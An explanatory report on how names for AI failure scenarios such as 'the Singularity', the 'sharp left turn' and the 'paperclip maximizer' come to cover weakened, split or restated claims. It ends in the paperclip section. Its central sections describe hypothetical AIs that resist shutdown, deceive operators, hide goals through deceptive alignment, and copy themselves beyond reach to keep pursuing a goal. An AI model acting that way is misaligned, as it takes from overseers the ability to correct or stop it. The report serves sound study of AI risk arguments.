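# How names for AI failure scenarios outlast the claims they were coined for

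## Labels, claims and three kinds of revision

An AI failure scenario describes how advanced artificial intelligence could go badly wrong, including what kind of system people build, what it does, and why nobody stops it in time. Researchers and amateurs have written many of these scenarios in papers, in books and, to an unusual degree, on web forums such as LessWrong. The better known ones have short names. A "paperclip maximizer" is an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips. A "sharp left turn" is the point where an AI's abilities spread to many new tasks but its good behaviour does not. "Recursive self-improvement" is AI improving AI in a loop, and "slow takeoff", in its plainest sense, is a gradual rise to machines far beyond human ability. These last two are stages at which something might go wrong, rather than failures in themselves.

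The argument behind one of these names can run to thousands of words, which is too long to repeat in a forum reply. With a name, a critic can write "I doubt the sharp left turn" without first retelling the argument, and a newcomer knows what to look up. This works only when everyone has the same thing in mind, and people often mean different things by the same name.

This report uses three technical terms throughout. Alignment means that an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is misaligned in a small way, however skilled it is. Generalization means that performance or behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training, as when a system trained on school mathematics solves research problems. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level, and writers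 disagree about how long it would last.

### Label, claim, argument

People usually discuss scenarios without distinguishing the label, the claim and the argument. The label is only the name. The claim is a statement, true or false, that a writer makes using the label. The argument is the writer's reasons for believing the claim.

Suppose that in 2015 someone coins "the midnight blackout" for the claim that AI systems running power grids will all fail together and without warning. The argument is that every grid operator buys the same software. If it then turns out that operators buy from six suppliers, the argument is gone, but the claim might still be true for some other reason. The author could also keep the label and change the claim, in one of three ways:

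- Weakening means using the label for a claim that asserts less: "Some grids will fail together, perhaps with little warning."
- Splitting means dividing one claim into several that people can accept or reject separately: "Grids will fail together" and "There will be no warning."
- Restating means saying afresh what the claim or its lesson is, so that it differs from the common understanding: "The point was always that nobody would remember how to run a grid by hand."

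After a weakening, people who read the 2015 post but never saw the sequel still have the old claim in mind. The label then has a strong reading and a weak one, and the strong reading includes everything in the weak one and more. Critics worry that this invites a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances the strong claim, retreats to the weak one when challenged, and later returns to the strong one.

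We can provisionally say that a label has survived a revision if someone makes claim A under the label in a dated text, someone later makes or concedes a different claim B, and people go on using the label for both. The text needs a date because recollections of what a name "originally meant" are poor evidence.

Two other kinds of word can look similar. "The AI revolution" was vague from the start, and nobody can say which claim it stood for, so there is no claim to revise. "Phlogiston" did stand for a specific claim, that burning things give off a substance. Chemists refuted and dropped it, and the word is now used only to refer to that mistake.

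### Trying the test on "the Singularity"

"The Singularity" is older than "sharp left turn" or "paperclip maximizer", and people in the AI industry still use it freely. It is a good case to try first because it is awkward.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did much to spread the word "Singularity" with *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create entities of greater than human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought they could arise through AI, computer networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology. Progress driven by such entities would be much faster, partly because they would create still more intelligent entities. Vinge called the result "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and named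 it the Singularity because it was a point where "our models must be discarded". The word already covered a forecast with dates, a cause, an acceleration and a limit on what anyone can foresee.

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered enough different theories that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, sorted them into three schools. In the post *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) gave each school a core claim and a bolder "strong claim".

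| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (the futurist Ray Kurzweil, among others) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much is coming. | Progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies, AI included, with fair precision. |
| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from anything before. | Knowing what a smarter mind would do takes a mind at least as smart, so the future past that point is absolutely unpredictable. |
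| Intelligence Explosion (Yudkowsky and I. J. Good, the statistician who coined that phrase) | Minds smarter than ours could make minds smarter still, which closes a feedback loop. | The loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits. |

Yudkowsky argued that the strong claims tend to contradict one another, while the core claims support one another. If technology speeds up, smarter-than-human minds will arrive sooner, and if those minds can improve on themselves, the world they make will be stranger than anything people now picture.

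Yudkowsky illustrated the second half with someone who predicts what computers will be like in 2099 by extending Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast relies on the strong form of Accelerating Change. It is impossible under the strong form of Event Horizon, because the forecaster is trying to predict a mind smarter than any human. It is wrong under the strong form of Intelligence Explosion, because progress will run faster than the old curve once the designers think at the speed of transistors. Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion conflict less clearly. A runaway ascent to superintelligence is itself a prediction about what happens after smarter-than-human minds arrive, but a defender of Event Horizon could reply that the limit on prediction applies to what those minds will do, not to whether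 they will grow smarter.

Yudkowsky also complained about uses of "Singularity" that made little or no claim. One was the newspaper reader's impression that some nerds expect something huge and unspecified. Another came from an old FAQ by the Extropians, a futurist group, which defined the Singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. Yudkowsky objected that this is only a definition, with no premises or consequences.

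The sorting did not settle how people used "Singularity". A few years later the Singularity Institute, the AI risk nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, was considering dropping the word from its name. The forum post *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* describes a potential supporter who sent a summary of the institute's mission to an AI researcher for an opinion. The researcher saw "Singularity" and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's technology curves, although the summary contained nothing about accelerating change. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its announcement of the new name said that its mission "remains the same" (MIRI 2013). It kept its claim and dropped the label, whereas usually the label outlasts the claim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also distanced himself from the term at the start of his book *Superintelligence*,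 setting aside the "miscellaneous notions" that people gather under it.

Others kept the word "singularity". The founders of the payments company Stripe wrote to investors in August 2026 that the world had entered the singularity on January 1st, while granting that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", as Kahn (2026) reported in *Welcome to the singularity*. Stripe had seen a boom in new businesses, with sign-ups rising 50% in a year. In October Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a speech to the International Monetary Fund, which he introduced in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) by saying that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". According to Kahn, Clark took the word to mean AI speeding up science to a pace that people will struggle to match. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had announced in July that the singularity had arrived, and ABC News' *OpenAI CEO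 Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the term as AI that can improve itself. These statements use nearly the same words to make different claims, so a year of good sales figures would support Stripe's claim but add very little support for the claim that AI can improve itself.

Altman's earlier version is milder than Vinge's in another respect. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) expected that living through it would feel "impressive but manageable", since "the singularity happens bit by bit" along one smooth curve. That is hard to reconcile with a runaway beyond any hope of control.

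### A revised claim or a shared name?

"The Singularity" literally passes the test. Vinge made claim A in 1993, Kurzweil and Altman made other claims later, and people still use the label for all of them. But it would be odd to call Kurzweil's curves a revision of Vinge's claim, because he used the word mainly for something else and neither narrowed nor withdrew what Vinge had claimed.

The word "singularity" had also been used for a different claim before Vinge. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever accelerating technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge quoted the passage in the paper that made the word famous, and remarked that von Neumann was apparently thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". In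 *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings in the literature and observed that Vinge's essay mixes several of them. Sandberg credited Bostrom with noticing the three main groupings in 1998, well before Yudkowsky's post.

People who remember an original meaning of "singularity" also disagree about what it was. Yudkowsky said it was the Event Horizon. According to the institute's post about alternate names, the word "used to mean" intelligence explosion, though the post listed the arrival of machine superintelligence and the event horizon as alternatives in parentheses.

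This case is therefore better described as a name that several claims shared from early on. To exclude such names, the test needs a further condition that B must be a response to A. Either the same writer changes the claim, or someone else takes up that particular claim and narrows it, divides it or explains it differently.

With that condition in place, the Singularity as a whole fails, but revisions do turn up inside it, in the work of single writers. Yudkowsky's is the clearest. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quoted an article of 1996 in which Yudkowsky argued from the speed of computers. Say that computing speed doubles for every two years of designers' work. Once AIs as capable as people do the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The total time is

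2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which speed would be infinite. Physics rules out the infinity, as Chalmers noted, though speed might still climb as far as physical law allows. The article put the Singularity no later than 2021. By the time Chalmers wrote, Yudkowsky had marked it "obsolete" and no longer endorsed either the date or the argument from hardware trends.

The 2007 post gives no date and does not depend on the doublings. Its core claim, that smarter minds could make smarter minds, is a substantial weakening of the 1996 article's claim. The strong claim that accompanies it is about as bold as before, but the argument for it is now that intelligence can be used to increase intelligence, rather than that hardware will keep improving along a curve.

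Vinge's wording changed too. In 1993, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had found that their most diligent extrapolations ended in "the unknowable". Vinge's slides for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) described what lies beyond the Singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". Slides are terse, and Vinge may not have meant to weaken the claim. Still, this wording is weaker than the Event Horizon school's strong claim, and Vinge used it two years before Yudkowsky listed Vinge as the school's advocate.

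## The sharp left turn: a claim that was split into parts

"Sharp left turn" is easier to trace than "the Singularity" because one person coined it in one dated text. Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, introduced it in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) for the point where an AI's capabilities begin to generalize far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He took the post from a longer draft and wrote at the top that he was "not terribly happy with it" but thought it better than nothing. Dozens of later forum posts link to it anyway.

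### Soares's argument

Soares expected that some team would eventually train an AI able to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less on its own. He thought it would not need specific training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without having evolved specifically for rocket engineering.

His reason was that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well", like a single deep hollow in a landscape, where a ball released almost anywhere on the slopes ends up at the bottom. Many different kinds of training push AI systems towards the same general competence because the lessons they teach about how to think accurately and usefully share a simple logical structure. Similarly, a few laws of arithmetic cover countless facts about adding up bags of apples and sharing them out.

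Goals have no such well. Soares calls whatever the AI is trying to achieve "a free parameter" of the capabilities well. Training corrects a system that plans badly, because the system fails at what it attempts, but nothing comparable corrects one that plans well for the wrong goal if it behaved acceptably on the cases its trainers checked. Yudkowsky had made much the same point earlier that year in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons for pessimism. He argued that reality "hits back" at a wrong belief, but not at a goal that only looks right in training.

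So far the argument shows only that an AI's goals could easily turn out wrong. Soares added that growing competence destroys good behaviour that training has already produced. Suppose developers have trained an AI to let them switch it off. An AI cannot pursue any goal while it is off, so one that reasons well enough will find grounds to resist being switched off. Soares expected this reasoning to override the trained behaviour.

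He illustrated this with a fictional company, OpenMind. Its staff train AIs in video games and simulations, and find that the AIs readily pursue objectives described in plain English. They also train them to let operators remove them from a game, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. All of this works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities improve quickly in areas far from its training. Lessons that made it think more clearly, such as not convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, still hold there. But the training to accept shutdown fails, and the system starts to deceive its operators where that is useful.

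Most of the evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of its genes an organism leaves behind, counting those that its relatives pass on. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, without thinking about fitness, and in their surroundings this served fitness well enough. When humans later became able to reason about fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without having children.

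Soares used the same history to argue that the change would be abrupt. The airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity achieved by life on Earth rise sharply once humans start building machines. The analogy is meant to support two conclusions, that capabilities can jump and that alignment can fail, but neither implies the other. A species could have gained capabilities suddenly while still working to spread its genes, or gradually stopped doing so over millions of years without any jump in capabilities.

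Soares explained in a footnote that he meant something closer to "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack, and not recursive self-improvement. He wrote that self-improvement would be one way to take a sharp left turn, but that humans outstrip the other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

In another footnote, Soares responded to the charge that nobody could ever prove him wrong. He listed in advance some findings that he would not count against his view, such as a language model answering moral questions as well as it answers other questions. He expected AIs to keep improving on alignment measures before the turn, and this to create a false sense of security. He admitted that, inconveniently, people who doubted his view in 2022 would probably go on doubting it until it was too late. A better technical understanding of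 intelligence could change his mind, as could AIs passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He could not say what the thresholds were, but he hoped to recognize them.

This is more candid than most forecasts, but it leaves the claim very hard to test. Soares and his critics both predict that alignment scores will rise, so a rise would not favour either of them. The thresholds would distinguish their views, but nobody has written those down.

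### The breakdown of August 2022

Two months later Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, published a distillation of the scenario with her colleagues Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong. They called it a work in progress and divided the scenario into numbered claims:

- Claim 1: An AI's capabilities will generalize far, to many domains that nobody optimized it for during training.
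  - Claim 1a (optional): This will happen in every domain at once.
  - Claim 1b (optional): It will come as a discrete jump and not as a smooth rise.
- Claim 2: Alignment techniques that worked on earlier systems will fail during this transition, so that developers need techniques of a different kind.
- Claim 3: Humans will be unable to prevent the transition or to align the AI through it. Either they do not notice, because it is too fast or they are not paying attention, or they notice and cannot make progress in time.

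The optional claims make the scenario more dangerous, but it doesn't require them. Sharpness is one of these optional claims, which is odd for something called a sharp left turn. An AI whose abilities spread field by field over three years would still fit the scenario if the old alignment techniques stopped working and nobody found new ones in time. Soares had described capabilities leaping and alignment failing "in the same stroke". Once the claim was split into parts, a reader could accept either of these without the other.

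Each claim also had its own support, mostly from Yudkowsky's list. Claim 1 rests on the idea that general intelligence has a "core", a most effective way of updating beliefs and choosing actions. Claim 1a rests on the idea that gains in different abilities are highly correlated. Claim 2 assumes that alignment has no similarly simple core, and that corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, is unnatural for a capable agent. Claim 3 assumes that people cannot coordinate to avoid building AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. That is a judgement about governments and companies, and knowing how neural networks learn doesn't help much in making it.

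The four researchers also suggested that capabilities could generalize far if an AI did much of its learning outside the training process, as human culture develops outside genetic evolution and much faster. For example, an AI might write notes to itself and build on them. They suggested that a jump could happen if many skills had been improving smoothly but the AI lacked one skill it needed to use them well. The missing skill might be situational awareness, which means knowing that it is an AI and how people train and deploy it. Observers would then see smooth progress on nearly every test, followed by an abrupt change in what the AI could do.

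Claim 1, that "there is" a system whose capabilities generalize far, could mean only that such a system is possible, and humans are good evidence for that. As someone acknowledged in a reply under the post, the scenario depends on the stronger claim that developers are likely to find and build one.

### A consensus scenario with a weaker Claim 2

In November 2022 a larger DeepMind group, which included all four researchers, compared ten accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to catastrophe and sorted them by technical cause (Kenton, Shah, Lindner and colleagues, *Threat Model Literature Review*, 2022). The causes include specification gaming, where an AI finds a way to score well without doing what its designers meant, and goal misgeneralization, where an AI learns a goal that fits its training but is wrong elsewhere. The standard example of goal misgeneralization, which the *International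 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) retells, is an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location.

The group classified the sharp left turn as goal misgeneralization, though they found Soares a little ambiguous on this. They credited him with identifying a problem at least as basic as the power-seeking in most other scenarios, but thought he gave little direct argument and relied heavily on the comparison with humans. They also saw little sign of sharp turns in existing systems, since training seemed to bring out abilities gradually, though they conceded that Soares would have expected this too. They suggested that accurate thinking might arrive before the pursuit of goals, so that people would get a superhuman tool before a superhuman agent.

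In a companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, the same group described a "consensus" scenario that its members could agree on, in which specification gaming and goal misgeneralization together produce an AI that seeks power. Its developers do not catch this because of deceptive alignment, meaning the AI behaves well to hide goals they would reject.

Krakovna later compared the two scenarios in a review note under the August post, probably written in the winter of 2023–24 during LessWrong's annual review of 2022 posts. She still endorsed the breakdown, and described the sharp left turn as a special case of the consensus scenario. The consensus scenario requires Claim 1 (capabilities generalize far) and Claim 3 (humans fail to intervene), but not Claim 1a or Claim 1b. It also does not require Claim 2 as first written, though Krakovna thought that it "probably relies on some weaker version" of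 Claim 2.

Claim 2 can be read strongly, as saying that existing alignment techniques are fundamentally unfit for systems beyond the transition, or weakly, as saying that some technique will fail in some way on a more powerful system. Krakovna's example of a weaker failure was that interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, might not detect deceptive reasoning. She expected most failures to be of this less fundamental kind. The difference matters for research because developers can improve a tool that missed something, whereas the strong reading implies that years of such improvements would be wasted.

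In Krakovna's note, "sharp left turn" still refers to the full set of claims, and the milder consensus scenario has a different name, so the claim was split rather than weakened. This case also meets the condition that "the Singularity" did not meet, because the DeepMind researchers were responding to Soares's own claim.

### Pope on the evolution analogy

Quintin Pope (2023) made the most detailed attack on the evolutionary evidence in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, which also circulates as *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Pope accepted that humans had gone through a sharp left turn but argued that the cause was specific to evolution.

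In most species, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it. Its genes pass to the next generation, but its experience does not. Pope supposed that a brain makes two learning updates a second. Over a generation of twenty years this comes to about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution makes a single one. Human culture then allowed people to pass on part of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times faster than through genetic change:

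1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 120,000 updates per generation, against evolution's one.

On this account, the human jump happened because culture began to save some of the enormous amount of learning that was being lost. It did not require brains to suddenly become much better. AI developers put most of their computing power into one large model rather than training a billion small learners and then deleting them, so AI has no similar body of lost learning to start saving.

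Pope concluded that evolution should carry no weight in forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration. He still thought a fast takeoff possible, either because AIs contribute to AI research or because they gather their own training data. But a takeoff of this kind would differ from the human case in four ways, which between them touch every part of the DeepMind breakdown:

- It would be less abrupt, which counts against Claim 1b (a discrete jump).
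- Researchers could experiment with both processes in advance, which counts against Claim 3 (humans cannot intervene).
- Capabilities would not spread to new fields without training data from those fields, which counts against Claim 1a (all domains at once) and partly against Claim 1.
- Alignment techniques would mostly keep working, which counts against Claim 2.

Pope supported the last of these with evidence from machine learning. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and did not expect any of the 88 pairings to interfere catastrophically. One technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. If developers worked out RLHF on models of one size and then changed how they balanced model size against data, Pope expected it to transfer with some ordinary engineering. He made an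 exception for techniques that depend on a model's internal structure, such as interpretability. He was more worried about AIs that refine their own training data, because feedback could carry a model away from human values. He also proposed a test that anyone could run by picking a technique and an advance at random and measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective.

The 88 pairings are good evidence about the sort of progress AI was making in 2023, but weaker evidence against Soares, because all eleven advances were modest improvements in efficiency or design and Claim 2 concerns a much larger change. Pope could reply that without the analogy to evolution there is little reason to expect such a change. That reply is strong against the 2022 post, which gave few other reasons, but it does not answer the attractor argument, which Soares stated separately and which does not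 depend on evolution.

Pope also disputed that human history shows alignment failing to generalize. Soares had said that evolution trained humans in one environment and they misbehaved in another. Pope replied that modern people did not grow up on the savannah. He argued that each brain learns from scratch in the world it is born into, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs on different data.

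### Millidge's reverse claim

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, turned Soares's slogan around. He had come across a passing remark in a paper on RLHF, that the model which judges answers usually generalizes better than the model which produces them. He gave five reasons for thinking this true in general:

1. Reward models, which score an AI's outputs, are often small additions to a much larger model, and they work well without much effort in training.
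2. An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad and leave it alone. Uncertainty about how to achieve something has no such easy remedy.
3. Checking is usually easier than producing. It takes far less work to verify a proof than to find one.
4. People rarely fail because they mistake bad situations for good ones. Mostly they do not know what they want, or cannot bring it about.
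5. Young children know what they like, even in new situations, long before they can arrange to get it.

Millidge disputes Claim 2 but does not dispute Claim 1, and his argument would hold whether capabilities rose slowly or in a jump. He cited the "general struggles of AI agents" as evidence that acting in the world is much harder than understanding it, but that evidence is now dated. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes capabilities as still improving exponentially. This does not refute his argument, because an AI can become good at acting and remain better at judging.

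The harder problem is that an AI can know what people value without caring about it. Soares anticipated this in his footnote about moral questions. He did not predict that AIs would fail to understand human values, just as humans can understand inclusive genetic fitness without caring about it. Four of Millidge's five reasons are about the ability to judge. His second reason is about behaviour, but it helps only if the AI is already inclined to be cautious on people's behalf. Millidge partly conceded the point, writing that he did not fully understand how to instil values in an AI, as opposed to teaching it what they are. He also warned that an AI might find and exploit errors in a reward model weaker than itself.

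Later evidence on Claim 2 is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found little evidence that goal misgeneralization was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI, and left open whether the problem would get easier or harder as capabilities grew. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, from March 2026, judged that more capable models were also more aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. This trend fits Millidge and Pope's view, but it also fits that of Soares, who had predicted it and told readers not to find it reassuring.

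*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) tries to make the question mathematical. It extends PAC learning, a theory of how many examples a learner must see before it will probably do well on new ones. In the extended version, the learner sees a sample from a family of proxies, which are imperfect stand-ins for what people want. Each proxy has its own scoring rule, examples and threshold for acceptable error. The aim is to find how many proxies the learner must see to do well on the rest of the family. Any guarantee depends on assumptions about how the observed proxies relate to the unobserved ones, and Soares and his critics disagree about that relationship. Soares would expect the situations after the turn to lie outside any family that developers had thought to sample.

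### Byrnes's reconstruction

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, reviewed the dispute in January 2025 and tried to rebuild the scenario without the evolution analogy, which he agreed was poor. He began with a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in, although nobody gave them any new data. Byrnes put this down to three ingredients:

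1. Generation: people produce ideas and pass them on.
2. Selection: they keep the ideas that hold up, either because experiments support them or because they can tell that the ideas make sense.
3. Open-ended accumulation: they build new ideas on the ones they kept, with no obvious limit.

He argued that Pope had explained only the first ingredient. AIs already take in and pass on ideas at a high rate, so that ability should not produce a sudden jump. But an AI that could also judge its ideas and build on them indefinitely would be new, and it could surpass today's human knowledge by as much as today's surpasses ancient Egypt's.

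To connect this with alignment, Byrnes imagined a demigod called Ev, who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to have high genetic fitness, so she gives them drives such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tests the design in the Africa of the time, and it works. She leaves them alone until 2025, and returns to find ice cream, hormonal birth control and people who explore imaginary landscapes from the sofa. Her humans have the same brains and drives, but they have filled the world with options that she never considered. Byrnes expected AI developers to have similar surprises, because an AI that keeps making discoveries changes its own circumstances, and its developers cannot test its motives in circumstances that do not exist yet.

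Byrnes thought each side was partly right. People can have firm preferences about things that nobody knows how to do. Byrnes, for example, had no idea how to make a super-plague but was firmly against making one. If developers can give an AI preferences like that, its good behaviour could extend well beyond its abilities, as Millidge and Pope hoped. But Byrnes doubted whether the preferences would survive many rounds of new ideas, including the AI's new ideas about itself. For the narrower case of an AI that uses these powers only on technical problems set by people, he thought success was possible but not assured. Overall, he leaned towards pessimism.

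Of the claims in the DeepMind breakdown, Byrnes kept Claim 1 and gave it a new mechanism. He came close to Claim 1a, since he expected AI to acquire the flexibility that lets human judgement work in every field. He did not need Claim 1b, and bet that the transition would be "more gradual than literally a single run" of training, perhaps a couple of years. He treated Claim 2 as a serious danger rather than a certainty. On Claim 3, he stressed that developers can supervise their AIs as they run, whereas Ev was absent for 100,000 years, but he expected people to waste whatever time the transition gave them.

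Some of what Byrnes wrote about AI's limits has since become outdated. He wrote that AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, and joked that he had not refreshed his news feed for several hours. AI has now proved several, including some that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open.

Byrnes also observed that public models lacked the full set of three ingredients, because they could not revise their permanent knowledge when they noticed a mistake. It is harder to say whether that still holds. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* reports that AI has begun to speed up AI development, but Byrnes had already explained, in the comments under his review, that he meant something else. He compared AIs that build better AIs to early humans breeding cleverer descendants. He was instead describing something like humans' progress from stone tools to nuclear weapons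 with essentially the same brains. By that standard, a new model does not count, however good it is and however much AI helped to build it, because a single AI would have to keep extending what it knows on its own.

### What the name covers now

A newcomer will probably first find the definition in the AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* wiki entry, last updated in December 2024. It describes a scenario in which an AI's capabilities generalize across many domains as it trains, while alignment properties that held earlier "fail to generalize to the new domains". The entry covers Claims 1 and 2 but doesn't mention a leap, a threat to the world from a single system, or a failure by humans to step in, all of which Soares had in mind. A reader who learns the name from the wiki can therefore accept the sharp left turn while rejecting much of what he predicted.

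A definition from DeepMind leaves out the other half of the claim, the failure of alignment. In a sequel to the August 2022 breakdown, Krakovna, Varma, Kumar and Rohin Shah called a sharp left turn "a possible rapid increase in AI system capabilities" and went on to discuss how to get through one. Speed is essential to this definition, while the failure of alignment is now something a good plan might avoid. The omission may only be shorthand, since the sequel is about applying alignment techniques during the turn. But read on their own, the two definitions have little in common beyond a growth in capabilities.

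The confusion appeared in the comments on Byrnes's review, where much of one argument was about a sudden change that Byrnes did not assert. A reader argued that progress would be fairly smooth because it takes so much computing power, and explained that the name made him "picture something getting out of control overnight". Byrnes replied that he was using the name for the change to AI that can learn autonomously and without limit, and that this need not happen overnight. The reader answered that he had understood this and did not think they disagreed much.

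Forum writers were still linking to Soares's post in November 2025. Late that year, an optimistic LessWrong post arguing that alignment was basically happening already used the heading "Sharp left turn?" for the objection that AIs behave well only because they are still too weak to take over. This is yet another claim, about what AIs would do if they had the chance, and it could be true even of an AI whose abilities had grown steadily.

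Other writers make parts of the argument without using the name. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* discusses "goal misgeneralisation" when explaining how misalignment arises. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), a post written at the AI company Goodfire, is closer to Soares's argument. It describes an AI that has learned a false rule from its training data, that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always begin with 2. Eventually the AI's code fails or its model of a bridge goes wrong, and it tracks down the error. The post then supposes that the AI has also picked up a wish to make people psychologically dependent on it. Nothing in the world shows the AI that this wish is a mistake, and whether it drops the wish depends on what else it happens to want. This is almost exactly the attractor argument, including a comparison with condoms, and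 it doesn't require a sudden jump.

Someone who says they doubt the sharp left turn could therefore be denying any of several claims. The table shows which of the DeepMind group's numbered claims each version of the sharp left turn depends on.

| Version | 1: capabilities generalize far | 1a: all domains at once | 1b: sudden jump | 2: alignment techniques fail | 3: humans cannot intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
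| Soares, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless they solve the problem first |
| DeepMind breakdown, 2022 | Yes | Optional | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| DeepMind sequel | Partly | No | Rapid, if not sudden | No | No |
| Consensus scenario (under another name) | Yes | No | No | Weak reading only | Yes |
| AI Alignment Forum wiki, 2024 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Byrnes, 2025 | Yes | Mostly | No | Likely | Likely |
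| *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (without the name) | Yes | No | No | Yes, by default | No |

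## The paperclip maximizer: a lesson that was restated

Other people analyzed Soares's claim about the sharp left turn piece by piece, but it was Yudkowsky, one of the people behind the paperclip maximizer, who said years later that most readers had learned the wrong lesson from it. In the story they knew, somebody asks an AI for paperclips and it turns the planet into paperclips. Yudkowsky said he had meant an AI that ends up wanting paperclips although nobody asked for any.

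### The early texts

The paperclip example grew out of an argument about whether very intelligent machines would automatically be good. In a December 1998 email exchange, Yudkowsky (1998) thought they would be, because if something was "really and truly and objectively the moral thing to do", superintelligent minds would be bound by the same reasoning. Bostrom answered that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral", since some very intelligent humans are also very wicked.

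By 2003 Yudkowsky had changed his mind. On 11 March he posted to the Extropians' mailing list, in a thread called "who cares if humanity is doomed". He said he would be less disturbed if he thought hostile AIs would have any of the qualities discussed there other than "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this looks stupid to us only because we judge it with our "full moral architectures", which the AI would not have. His point was that whatever replaced humanity might be worth nothing, however clever it was.

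Bostrom used paperclips twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper of the same year. He first used them to make a point about motives. A superintelligence could have as its only goal "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it would resist any attempt to change that goal, because an agent judges every option by its current goals. If the AI's goal changed, there would be fewer paperclips, so it would have no reason to allow the change.

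In the second passage, which discusses what could go wrong, a well-meaning team of programmers might "make a big mistake in designing" an AI's "goal system". The AI would then turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It is unclear whether Yudkowsky or Bostrom thought of paperclips first, and LessWrong's wiki has credited each of them at different times.

Neither of them described an AI that takes an order too literally. Bostrom even thought people could reduce the problem of badly worded requests by having the superintelligence help them work out "the real intention of our request".

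Yudkowsky used the example in early 2004 in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, a message to a futurist mailing list called SL4. He was answering someone who thought that a paperclip-making AI might start to wonder what paperclips are for. It might then switch from metal to plastic, then to report covers, which do the job better, and finally to magnetic media that make paper unnecessary. Yudkowsky asked what any of that would matter to "a mind that only wants paperclips". The other person had assumed that the AI would care about what people use paperclips for.

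Writers on AI risk now call this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. They also use paperclips to explain instrumental convergence, in which very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. Yudkowsky himself used them this way in a summary that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted and answered on Econlib (2016), which said that a paperclip maximizer does not hate you, but you are made of atoms it could use to make paperclips.

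### Two stories with different remedies

Both ideas are about what an AI does once it wants paperclips, but the dispute over the lesson is about how it came to want them.

Suppose an office-supplies company gives a very capable AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI buys steel and then buys steelworks. By the time the directors tell it to stop, it has already copied itself to places they cannot reach, because stopping would mean fewer paperclips. This is an outer alignment failure, because the AI is pursuing exactly the goal it was given and that goal was wrong.

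The remedy is a better goal, since the goal is what failed. The directors could have set a limit of 10,000 paperclips or a budget, or told the AI to check with them before doing anything drastic. None of this is easy to get right. For example, an AI that must be certain it has made 10,000 paperclips might build ever larger machines to recount them.

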